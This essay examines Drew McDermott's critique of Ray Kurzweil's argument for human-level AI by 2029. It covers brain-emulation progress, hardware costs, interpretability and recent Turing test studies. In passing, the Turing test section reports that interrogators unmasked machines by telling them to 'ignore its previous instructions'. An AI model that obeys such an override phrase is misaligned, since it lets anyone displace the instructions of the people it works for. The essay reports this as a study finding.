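# Drew McDermott's 2006 critique of Ray Kurzweil's argument for human-level AI by 2029

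## Kurzweil's case for human-level AI by 2029

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that computers would match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s. Drew McDermott, a professor of computer science at Yale University, criticized the book in a seven-page review, *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2006. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher more sympathetic to Kurzweil's forecast, replied in the same journal in 2007. The account of McDermott's review below relies entirely on the passages that Goertzel quoted and paraphrased.

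Proulx (2007), summarizing Goertzel's article, lists three objections from the review: that Kurzweil gives no proof that the transformation he describes is on its way, that scanning a brain into a computer would not explain human intelligence, and that it is unrealistic to suppose that machines will augment their own capacities without limit. How serious these objections are depends on what Kurzweil argued, and his argument has more parts than its reputation suggests.

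### The inventor and the reviewer

Kurzweil's publisher credits him with inventions in text recognition, speech recognition and musical synthesis, and that work led him to forecasting. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) recalls concluding in the 1970s that most inventions fail because their timing is wrong, even when the engineers can get them to work. He began to model how quickly processors, memory and communications were improving, so that he could design products for the components that would exist at launch. Later he extended the same trends decades ahead. By 2001 he had settled on dates close to those in the book. In a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in the forum post *Is Ray Kurzweil's prediction accuracy still being tracked*, he expected $1,000 to buy enough hardware to emulate a brain by 2020 and the software to arrive around 2030.

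McDermott (1949–2022) took his doctorate at MIT, joined Yale in 1976 and retired in 2018, according to his obituary, Beecher & Bennett's *Drew V. McDermott* (2022). He worked on automated planning, in which a program finds a sequence of actions that reaches a goal, and on non-monotonic logic, which lets a program withdraw a conclusion when new facts come in. After years of advocating that AI should rest on formal logic, he published a critique of that programme in 1987, partly because he and Steve Hanks had found a flaw in the existing logical treatments of change over time. He also had a long-standing interest in the philosophy of mind, and his 2001 book *Mind and Mechanism* dealt with computational models of consciousness. He therefore came to Kurzweil's book open to the possibility that machines could have minds.

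### The argument in five steps

Kurzweil predicts what he calls "strong AI" and others call human-level AI, a machine that matches the full range of human intelligence. He contrasts it with "narrow AI", which equals or beats people at one specific task, such as reading an electrocardiogram. His criterion for strong AI is the Turing test. As he describes it in *A (Kind of) Turing Test*, a judge questions a computer and a person through a terminal, without seeing either, and must work out which is which. The machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports that Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet on the result with the software pioneer Mitchell Kapor. In *Why I Think I Will Win*, Kapor stresses that the conversation may cover anything in human experience, real or imagined, which makes the test much harder than a chat on a fixed topic.

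The first chapter of the book gives the argument as part of a long list of principles. Without the entries on nanotechnology and the fate of the universe, it comes to this:

1. The computing power that a dollar buys grows exponentially, doubling about every year.
2. Hardware equal to a human brain therefore becomes available in supercomputers by about 2010 and in machines the size of a personal computer by about 2020.
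3. Brain scanning also improves exponentially, and researchers turn the scans into working models of brain regions soon after they get them.
4. By the mid-2020s, then, researchers will have effective models of the whole brain, from which they can take the software of human intelligence.
5. With both hardware and software in hand, computers pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s.

Kurzweil thinks most bad forecasts come from a failure to grasp exponential growth, which is growth by repeated multiplication. He illustrates it with a lake whose lily pads double every few days. The owner goes on holiday when they cover less than one per cent of the water, and seven doublings later they cover the whole lake. His historical example is the human genome. He writes that in 1990, biochemists who had just spent a year transcribing one ten-thousandth of it doubted that anyone could finish in fifteen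 years, because they assumed the pace would stay the same.

Kurzweil accepts that no one can predict how a single project will turn out, but he argues that technological progress as a whole is predictable. He compares projects to molecules in a gas, whose individual paths are unpredictable even though the laws of thermodynamics predict the behaviour of the whole gas very well. He also accepts that any one exponential trend ends. When engineers can shrink transistors no further, he expects another technology, probably three-dimensional molecular circuits, to continue the exponential growth.

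### How much computing, and when

Kurzweil measures the computing power of both brains and machines in calculations per second (cps). In his questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimates that "a functional equivalent to all the regions of the brain" would need about 10¹⁶ cps, though he notes that some estimates are 100 times lower. Such a machine would do what each region does without simulating the chemistry of every cell, which would presumably take more computing power.

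In 2005 the fastest machine, IBM's Blue Gene/L, ran at about 10¹⁴ cps. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ around 2010, and in Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) he used the semiconductor industry's projections to argue that $1,000 would buy that much computing power by around 2020. The brain's computing capacity is uncertain, but if computing power per dollar doubles every year, a hundredfold error in the estimate moves the date by less than seven years.

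Accounts of the book differ on how much computing power $1,000 will buy around 2030. In a timeline printed by the German trade paper Computerwoche, it buys a computer a thousand times more powerful than the human brain in 2030, which would be 10¹⁹ cps. In AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a page-by-page reconstruction of the argument, it buys about 10¹⁷ cps in the early 2030s, or ten times the power of a brain. Kurzweil's first chapter doesn't resolve the difference because it gives no price for either date. He gives the larger figure in his questions and answers, and that figure is the one that follows from his growth rate, because ten annual doublings from 2020 multiply the starting figure by 1,024.

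The smaller figure comes from a later passage where Kurzweil estimates the computing capacity the world will produce each year. He assumes annual spending of $10¹² and arrives at a total of 10²⁶ to 10²⁹ cps. That is 10¹⁷ to 10²⁰ cps per $1,000, so 10¹⁷ appears to be his cautious estimate. The choice doesn't affect the 2029 forecast, because computing capacity equal to a brain's would cost very little by then on either figure.

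### Why the software carries the argument

The first two steps of Kurzweil's case are a hardware extrapolation. They date the arrival of AI by extending the past growth of computing power per dollar. Critics and admirers often describe the whole case this way, but Kurzweil wrote that hardware capacity is "necessary but not sufficient", in a passage AI Impacts quotes, and called the software of intelligence "even more critical". Without it, he said in the interview *Kurzweil, Ray*, "we'll just have very fast calculators."

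Kurzweil's dates also show that his forecast depends on the steps about scanning and modelling. He expects cheap brain-scale hardware in 2020 but a machine that passes the Turing test only by 2029, because, as he told the computing magazine ACM Ubiquity, the software "will take a little longer". If the hardware had become cheap in 2010, his reasoning would still have given a date in the late 2020s.

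To support these claims, Kurzweil said that the resolution of brain scanning, in both space and time, was doubling each year, as was the size of the databases that held the results. Researchers had models or simulations of a couple of dozen of the brain's several hundred regions, including the cerebellum, which holds more than half of its neurons. IBM was building a simulation of about 10,000 neurons from the cortex, with tens of millions of connections between them. Kurzweil thought it conservative to expect effective models of the entire brain within twenty years, though in Forbes he wrote "most of the brain". Twenty years was generous in one respect, because if the number of modelled regions had also doubled every year, the rest would have been modelled in four or five years.

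In July 2006, Kurzweil gave a further reason for thinking human-level AI manageable in a talk to the fellows of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, McDermott's own professional body. Chao and Aggarwal (2006) took notes on the talk in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium*. The brain has some hundred trillion connections, but the genome that directs its construction compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes. Kurzweil inferred that the design must be far simpler than the finished organ, and that the brain produces most of its detail by self-organising as it grows and learns. The genome's size limits the length of the inherited design, but not the time researchers might need to work that design out.

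Kurzweil expected people to learn from the models, not just use them for brain emulation, which means running a detailed copy of a brain's structure and activity on a computer. Asked whether the plan was simply to copy a human brain into a supercomputer, he said he would rather describe it as coming to understand the brain's methods and adding them to the toolkit engineers use to build AI. He told the fellows that ordinary AI research and the study of human thought would supply ideas too. McDermott doubted that scanning would teach anyone how intelligence works.

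AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil argues software will develop fast but never measures its progress in years or compares it with the hardware curve. His argument therefore does not show that the software will be ready by 2029. He can chart the resolution of scanners and the size of databases, but his forecast depends on understanding the brain, and for that he relies on the claim that models follow closely behind data. His figure of two decades is a judgement about that lag, and a reader could accept all his graphs and still expect the lag to be fifty years.

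### The Turing test in 2029 and the Singularity in 2045

The Singularity in the book's title is a later and much larger event. Kurzweil defines it as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it irreversibly transforms human life. He took the term from earlier writers, including the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1983 of an approaching "technological singularity". The term is an analogy to a black hole, whose event horizon hides what lies beyond it.

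He dates this period to 2045 and calls human-level AI "just the precursor". Between the two, he expects machines to gain access to their own designs and improve them in ever shorter cycles, until people without enhancements can no longer follow.

Kurzweil derives the 2045 date for the Singularity from a separate calculation. He puts all living human intelligence at 10²⁶ cps, allowing 10¹⁶ cps for each of roughly ten billion brains. He expects the world to manufacture at least that much computing capacity every year by the early 2030s, but he does not call this the Singularity because it does not yet expand our intelligence profoundly enough. He sets the date at 2045 because he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ cps by the mid-2040s, which makes each year's production a billion times the capacity of all human brains. AI Impacts finds this threshold arbitrary, since it is unclear why a billion times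 humanity's capacity is the right amount if machines equal to all of humanity would not transform the world in the 2030s. This part of the book is a hardware extrapolation, which may be why the rest has been described as one too.

Kurzweil's Singularity, which he forecasts for 2045, needs human-level machines to start it, but his 2029 forecast does not depend on the Singularity. Someone could expect a machine to pass the Turing test in 2029 and still think the self-improvement story fanciful. If the Singularity did not arrive in 2045, that would not count against the 2029 forecast.

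### Hype and public enthusiasm

Kurzweil's prediction of 2029 put him well outside expert opinion. At a Dartmouth College conference in July 2006 marking the field's fiftieth anniversary, John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", said human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056. Kurzweil later recalled in Wired's *Ray Kurzweil on Turing tests, brain extenders and AI ethics* that the consensus at the conference was that it would take 50 years, while his own estimate was 23.

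McDermott had worried about inflated expectations for AI long before Kurzweil's book appeared. In 1984, when companies were investing heavily in AI, he opened a conference panel in Austin, Texas, by describing a "deep unease" among researchers who had worked in the field for more than a few years. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the fear that expectations had risen too high and would end in disaster. A bust followed, which people in the field came to call the AI winter.

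Kurzweil drew a different lesson from the same episode. Railways boomed and then crashed in the nineteenth century, as internet companies did around 2000, and both technologies went on to change the world. He thinks such cycles are often a sign that a real revolution is coming. He may be right about the technology over several decades, but researchers can still lose their funding during a bust.

Goertzel thought Kurzweil was helping the field by getting the public excited about machines with general intelligence, a goal that most AI research had set aside for narrower problems. But in Proulx's summary, Goertzel also attributed AI's periods of decline partly to researchers' own overoptimistic promises, which is close to what McDermott feared. Goertzel found Kurzweil too sure of himself and preferred Vinge's emphasis on how little anyone can know about the future. Because people tend to be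 overconfident, he wanted the predictions to come with confidence intervals, giving a range of years instead of a single date.

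## The objection that copying a brain does not explain intelligence

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI depends on neuroscientists turning brain scans into an understanding of how people think. McDermott doubted that scanning would produce this understanding. He argued that better scans help only if researchers also work out what the neurons compute, so progress in scanning is weak evidence that understanding will follow. His second objection would hold even if the science were finished. He argued that even a perfect duplicate of a person would not confirm AI, because it would not establish computationalism, a philosophical thesis about what minds are.

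### More data about the brain

Kevin Shapiro, who worked on the neuroscience of higher mental functions, also doubted that scanning would explain intelligence. The magazine Commentary published his hostile review of Kurzweil's book in December 2005. In a letter to the editor, Kurzweil replied that data about the brain was doubling every year and that he expected researchers to have "the principles of operation of human intelligence" within 25 years. Shapiro answered that twice as much data about how the brain looks does not give anyone twice as good an understanding of how it works. He added that scanning could so far answer few interesting questions about the nature of thought.

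Kurzweil and Shapiro disagreed most concretely about the cerebellum. Kurzweil cited its simulation as a success and added that only a few genes control its design. Shapiro replied that it has a handful of cell types in a neat repeating pattern, which anatomists first described more than a hundred years ago. What the cerebellum contributes to thought depends on its inputs and outputs, and Kurzweil had conceded that researchers did not yet know all of those. The example supports McDermott's objection, because anatomists had long known the wiring pattern without learning what the cerebellum adds to thought, and a sharper picture of the same wiring would not obviously have helped them.

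Kurzweil's example from hearing was better. Researchers had simulated more than a dozen regions of the auditory cortex, run listening tests on the simulation, and got results very similar to those from real brain regions. Shapiro thought such models only confirmed the plausibility of theories scientists already had. This slightly understates their value, since a model that passes a detailed test does support the theory behind it. But if scientists need the theory before they can build the model, slow progress in theory will hold back modelling.

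Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen later made a fuller argument of this kind against Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity. According to AI Impacts' summary, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, Allen thought the software for human-level AI could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from duplicating brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. He expected understanding to come slowly because the more scientists learn about the brain, the more complicated they find the next level to be. Duplication has the same problem, because a scan shows where the parts are, but a modeller also has to know how each part behaves. Allen also thought building from scratch was unlikely, because AI research did not seem to be improving exponentially.

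AI Impacts objected that Allen measured neither how fast the two fields were progressing nor how far they had to go, so his argument could not rule out a date. McDermott's doubt cannot rule one out either. He removes a reason to expect an understanding of the brain by the 2020s, but he does not estimate when it will come.

### What a perfect duplicate would prove

McDermott defined computationalism as the view that a creature has a computational state independent of its physical material, and that this state determines its mental state. If the first claim is true, the same mental processing could run in neurons or in silicon. If the second is also true, anything that ran it would have the same thoughts and feelings.

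If someone built a copy of a person out of living cells and the copy behaved exactly like the original, this would be no evidence for computationalism, because the copy would be made of the same material as the original and its mind might depend on that material. McDermott is plainly right about this case.

Suppose the copy is a brain emulation running on a computer, and it too behaves exactly like the original. Because it has none of the original's biological material, its success would be strong evidence that whatever produces intelligent behaviour can work in a different material. It would not show whether the emulation is conscious. David Gelernter, another Yale computer scientist, explained why in a letter that Commentary printed alongside Kurzweil's. A computer can simulate the structure of a brick, but nobody can build a house with the simulation. Consciousness might depend on the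 exact molecules of the brain in the way that "brickness" depends on baked clay, in which case the emulation would act like a person without feeling anything.

In *The Singularity*, a reply to 26 commentaries on his earlier article, the philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes the two kinds of copy in similar terms. A perfect simulation of a brain duplicates its functions but not its physical makeup. Someone who believes that consciousness is biological can therefore accept that such a simulation is possible and still deny that it is conscious.

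McDermott's complaint about duplicating a brain is sound as a point about consciousness, but it barely weakens Kurzweil's forecast. The Turing test tests behaviour, and an emulation could pass it whether or not computationalism is true. The complaint matters more to researchers who want AI to explain the mind, because an emulation that nobody understood would explain very little.

Goertzel replied that a working emulation would be an existence proof that a digital computer can have human-level intelligence. If intelligence is a matter of what a system can do, this answers the complaint about duplicates. The doubt about understanding remains, because people could have a working emulation without knowing why it worked.

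Goertzel had a different reply to that doubt. He argued that researchers could study and alter an emulated brain in ways that are impossible with a living one. They could stop it, read off the state of every neuron, disable a region, and run the same conversation again. They could therefore build the emulation first and use it to learn how intelligence works. In Proulx's summary, Kurzweil's own route follows the same order.

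Chalmers makes the same point against the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who had argued that designing a system more intelligent than people requires complete self-knowledge. Chalmers answers that brute-force emulation could produce human-level AI "without much theoretical understanding", and that the theory could come later, from experiments on the emulation. If he is right, McDermott's doubt applies much more to explaining intelligence than to building it. But Chalmers was defending a timescale of centuries. He guessed that good simulations of individual cells, their connections and their plasticity (the way connections change with experience) would probably exist by the end of this century. He allowed another century for any remaining structure that matters, and one more for the body and its surroundings.

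Both replies also assume that a working emulation exists. Building one takes less theory than explaining intelligence does, but modellers still need to know how strong each connection is and how it changes over time, and a scan may not contain that information.

### Brain maps and working models by 2026

Kurzweil predicted that researchers would have effective models of the whole human brain by the mid-2020s. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed how far researchers had got with five species. The table combines their findings with neuron counts from a companion summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, and from later accounts of the fly and the mouse.

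| Species | Neurons | Wiring map at the level of single connections | What models reproduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | Complete, in about ten datasets | Basic behaviours, in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 139,000 in the female brain | Complete for the adult brain in both sexes | Neural responses and circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Under a million | Images of the whole brain, with tracing in progress | Aspects of eye control and responses to a moving scene |
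| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons | Pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully checked | No behaviour; test runs near full scale with simplified neurons |

The worm is the hardest case for Kurzweil's claim that models follow soon after data. Biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986. Almost forty years later, modellers could reproduce some of its behaviours but had not faithfully emulated the animal, even though it has only about 300 neurons.

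The fruit fly is a better case for him, because a scan of its brain turned into a working model almost at once, with very little theory. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, describes a whole-brain model that Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, the same year as the papers on the first complete map of an adult fly's brain. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs until they reach a threshold, then fires. The modellers gave every neuron identical properties. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses on the map by a single constant for the whole brain, which they found by trial and error, and made it positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. This crude method was enough to produce simple behaviours when they stimulated the right cells.

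Mineault also explains why the fly may be unusually easy. Its wiring is much the same from one animal to the next and drives most of what its brain does, whereas learning accounts for much of what the mammalian cortex does. The map also omits much, including the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems demonstrated a simulated fly with 139,255 neurons that walks and grooms itself in a virtual body. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) reports that the simulated fly cannot form a memory because the model has no rules for changing its connections.

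In September 2026 the research centre HHMI Janelia and Google publicized a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Hobbyists soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. In some, the programmer had trained a controller on top of the connectome, and the controller was flexible enough that it could have learned the game without the connectome. An existence proof of Goertzel's kind would have to exclude such help.

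Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" only if it produces the right outputs through the same internal causes as the brain. They call a model that matches only the outputs a simulation. Their example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which may convincingly imitate the writer's style and opinions but will probably invent an answer when asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

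By their standard, the obstacle is the one McDermott pointed to. They call inferring a brain's function directly from its structure "an unsolved challenge", and they say a model's parameters often cannot be determined from recordings of activity alone. Computing power is less of a problem. One graphics processor can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, though memory and the links between processors still limit models of mammal brains.

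The data also grew more slowly than Kurzweil expected. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that recordings of neural activity captured about a hundred times as much information per second in 2025 as in 2008. Doubling every year would have multiplied the figure by more than 100,000. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, halving about every five years. Neither rate is close to Kurzweil's annual doubling, although these are not exactly the quantities he charted.

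Slow progress may partly reflect a lack of effort, since fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The work is also expensive. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and that checking the traced neurons by hand would cost another $7–21 billion. Automated tracing has since sharply cut the cost of checking. The companion summary suggests that emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within a decade. A human emulation, by its estimate, would cost more than $10 billion and is at least about a decade away, so Kurzweil's route will not produce human-level AI by 2029.

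### Training instead of copying

Engineers produced capable AI by training artificial neural networks rather than copying brains. These networks are programs with up to trillions of numbers, which a training procedure adjusts little by little until the outputs improve. This is closest to Allen's third route, building an equivalent from scratch, except that the engineers design the training and do not work out the resulting mechanism themselves. Max Schons, who led the brain emulation report, described large language models as brain simulators "in a sense" in the Allen Institute's *how far are we from a human brain simulation*. The models can match some human behaviour without copying the architecture that produces it in people.

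Neither Kurzweil's case nor McDermott's objections centred on this possibility, but Kurzweil gave an early example of it in his letter to Commentary. He wrote that a Google group had built translators between English and Arabic by having software learn from large collections of matching texts, although nobody on the team spoke Arabic. Shapiro replied that the Arabic-to-English system scored about 0.52 on a scale where 1 meant equivalent to a human translation. It had no way to represent grammar, and he added that machine learning had taught us little about human intelligence. He had a point, but such systems later improved enormously without that understanding.

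Goertzel's prediction was closer to what happened. Proulx reports that Goertzel proposed putting learning programs into virtual worlds such as Second Life, perhaps as talking parrots that would pick up language from thousands of human users. Goertzel thought this could produce general intelligence before anyone emulated a whole human brain. Language models learned from text instead of in virtual worlds, but huge numbers of people wrote that text, and the models arrived well before emulation. Chalmers also named machine learning as a path that might bypass self-knowledge.

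Trained neural networks offer an indirect test of McDermott's doubt. Researchers can read every connection strength in a network, record the activity of every unit, and switch units off at will. This gives them the equivalent of a perfect brain scan and the freedom to experiment that Goertzel wanted from an emulation. If complete data led quickly to understanding, researchers should have quickly come to understand these networks.

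So far, complete access to an AI model has not been enough to explain it. Researchers still have to investigate what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic spent years trying to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how the components interact. In December 2026, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team had shifted towards work likely to help with AI safety immediately or within 18 months. His reasons included a growing need to find out why models had misbehaved. Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

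Even an explanation that looks right can be worthless. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, recall a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Using standard statistics, the neuroscientists found regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. Méloux and colleagues note that several popular interpretability methods likewise produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random connection strengths.

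Some researchers are more hopeful. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he labels a working hypothesis, argues that people can now understand most neurons even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap examined what each neuron adds to a language model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). In their samples, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. Facts were spread across many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts. Others have stopped trying to read the neurons directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another's internal activity in ordinary language and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. Better reconstruction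 suggests that the description kept more of the information, although the training does not directly reward faithful explanations.

McDermott's argument was about brains, which may be easier or harder to understand than trained networks, so the networks are only indirect evidence about it. They support his view that complete access to a system's parts does not quickly explain how it thinks. But they weaken that view as a reason to expect human-level AI to arrive slowly, because engineers made the systems far more capable while the explanations lagged behind. They also support part of Goertzel's reply, since Shone and Dunlap tested their ideas by switching neurons off and moving the neurons' outputs to other layers, which nobody could do to a living brain with similar precision.

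## Whether the 2029 date was justified, and how it stands in 2026

McDermott complained that Kurzweil had not proved his case. In *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, Goertzel (2007) answered that Kurzweil was arguing for what is likely, which does not require a proof. Goertzel is right about the standard, because nobody can prove a claim about technology 24 years ahead. A reviewer who insisted on proof would also have to reject the forecast that AI will take a century.

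Still, someone who argues that an outcome is likely should say how likely, and Goertzel faulted Kurzweil for giving dates without confidence intervals. The date 2029 alone doesn't show whether Kurzweil would be surprised if human-level AI arrived in 2035. If he had given, say, an 80% chance of it arriving between 2022 and 2045, readers would have known how precise he meant the date to be.

### Why a weak argument can still give the right date

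Suppose a reader in 2006 gave Kurzweil's brain-scanning route a 30% chance of producing human-level AI by 2029, and gave other methods a 20% chance if scanning failed. The total chance would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44%. If a critic then showed that scanning had no chance of working by 2029, the total would fall to 20%, so the forecast could still come true even though Kurzweil's argument for it had failed.

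Good arguments can also lead to false forecasts. Someone who is justifiably 90% sure will still be wrong one time in ten. Whether human-level AI arrives by 2029 is therefore a poor test of Kurzweil's reasoning, and checking his premises one by one makes more sense.

Kurzweil could answer the charge that AI arrived by a route he did not rely on. He could say that brain scanning was one of the single projects he considers unpredictable, and that the general trend led to AI by another route. But he got the late 2020s from his timetable for scanning and modelling the brain. Without that timetable, the general trend is much better evidence that human-level AI will arrive eventually than that it will arrive by 2029.

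### What $1,000 buys

The hardware premise is the easiest to check. Kurzweil expected $1,000 of hardware to perform about 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020, his estimate of the speed needed for a functional equivalent of the brain. Graphics processors, chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once, usually offer consumers the most computing per dollar. The table uses Nvidia's launch prices and rated peak speeds for two cards in the same product line, the RTX 3080 from September 2020 and the RTX 5080 from January 2025.

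| Card | Launch price | Precision | Operations per second | Per $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3080 | $699 | 32-bit | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 4.3 × 10¹³ | About 230 times |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | 32-bit | 5.6 × 10¹³ | 5.6 × 10¹³ | About 180 times |
| RTX 3080 | $699 | 4-bit | 9.5 × 10¹⁴ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | About 7 times |
| RTX 5080 | $999 | 4-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | Under 6 times |

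Precision is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Neural networks still work well with coarse numbers, so engineers often run finished models at 4 bits. The 4-bit speeds are somewhat overstated because Nvidia counts multiplications by zero that the chip skips. The prices in all four rows exclude the rest of the computer, and shops often charged more than the launch price.

At 32 bits, Kurzweil's figure for 2020 was too high by a factor of more than 200. He also overestimated the growth rate. Computing power per dollar rose by about a third between the two launches at either precision, whereas annual doubling would have multiplied it about twentyfold. To reach 10¹⁶ at 32 bits, a card sold in 2026 would have to provide 180 times as much computing power per dollar as the RTX 5080. His forecast for supercomputers was more accurate. He expected them to reach 10¹⁶ around 2010,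 and Japan's K computer did so in 2011.

How badly the premise failed depends on what counts as a calculation, which Kurzweil's unit does not define. He acknowledged lower estimates of the brain's capacity, around 10¹⁴. The 2020 card reaches about half that figure at 32 bits and more than ten times it at 4 bits. Almost any card of the period can be called a success or a failure, depending on the definitions used.

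### Where the computing power came from

Even so, computing power mattered enormously to AI. Training a larger network on more examples takes more calculations, and so does letting a finished model work longer on a problem. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, writes in *AI in 2030* that "Compute scaling is the key to AI progress," and also lists better algorithms and data as crucial.

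Companies got most of the extra computing power by spending more money. In a November 2026 item on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* page, Josh You put Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. The quarterly rate rose roughly ninetyfold within three years. This spending includes the cost of serving customers as well as training, but nothing on the hardware side grew that fast.

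Kurzweil expected the world's spending on computation to rise from a starting point that AI Impacts puts at over $100 billion a year. But he used this increase only to date the Singularity. The standard in his argument for 2029 was a machine that an individual could afford, and his charts of how much computation $1,000 would buy did not indicate that a few companies would each spend billions of dollars a quarter.

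Once a company's AI reaches a given level of ability, the price of that level drops quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found a yearly fall of about 24-fold on one set of mathematics problems and only threefold on a harder set, and an older Epoch AI analysis that found a range from 10-fold to 1,000-fold. Cheaper chips can explain only a small part of this. The rest must come mainly from algorithms and training methods that get the same answers with fewer calculations.

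Ordinary hardware now does far more than its raw speed would suggest. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a single consumer graphics processor trail the most advanced models by a year or less on several measures. Kurzweil's hardware was late, but much of what he wanted from it turned out not to need 10¹⁶ calculations per second, which complicates the argument for both sides. Still, the falling price of existing abilities is weak evidence about when machines will gain the remaining ones.

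### Short Turing tests

Kurzweil's criterion was the Turing test, and by 2026 researchers had run it under controlled conditions. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator used a split screen to exchange messages with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. If interrogators can't tell the two apart, they should choose the machine about half the time.

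Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the actual human in 73% of its games, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1 in 56%. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture. When GPT-4.5 was told only to convince the interrogator that it was human, its rate fell to 36%, which was not significantly better than the 23% for ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

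The interrogators didn't question the witnesses very hard. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. They did best when they typed something bizarre or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions, but few of them tried this. The students were harder to fool than the online participants. LLaMa, playing its character, won 45% of games against the students and 65% against the online participants. Jones and Bergen then ran 396 fifteen-minute games with GPT-5 in place of the retired GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 also won at least half the time.

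Longer sessions in Finnish gave a similar result. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail because there is less Finnish text to train on and spoken Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. They had the model write its own instructions, so the result can't be credited to a researcher's skill at writing prompts. In 36 games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 got it wrong and three were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human were wrong more often than right, because the model was good at it.

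Thirty-six games is a small sample, though. The spread of the scores is compatible with judges being right about two-thirds of the time, so the sample could easily have failed to reveal a modest ability to spot the machine. Although the games were long, they averaged only about five questions each.

Software can spot the machines much better than people can. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) gave automatic judges 557 pairs of conversations from the five-minute games. GPTZero, a commercial detector that looks for statistical patterns in text, picked out the human in 89% of pairs, while the original interrogators did so in 55%. Playing a character helped the machines fool people and language models but made little difference to GPTZero. The machines' writing therefore still differed from human writing in ways that people talking to them mostly didn't notice.

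### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's bet with Mitchell Kapor sets a much harder test. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules. Three judges each interview four candidates by text, one computer and three people, and spend two hours on each. That makes 24 hours of interviews per trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer has to meet two conditions:

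1. At least two of the three judges decide that it is human.
2. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank is at least as high as that of two of the three people.

Even a machine that nobody could tell from a person would fail the second condition by chance in somewhat under half of trials, because some of the four candidates must rank near the bottom. The committee that runs the test will also have to decide how to combine the results of several trials, since the rules leave this open. Judges can't use detectors like GPTZero, because they must be people whose intelligence no machine has enhanced, and the definition excludes help from an external computer.

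Passing a five- or fifteen-minute test doesn't show whether a machine would pass a two-hour one with judges chosen for the job. Kapor was counting on the breadth of a free conversation to expose the machine, and some evidence supports him. Segersven and Henttonen recall an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model could use the slang and state the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. However, Jones and Bergen found that questions about human experiences were among the least effective for telling people from machines, presumably because people have written so much about those experiences.

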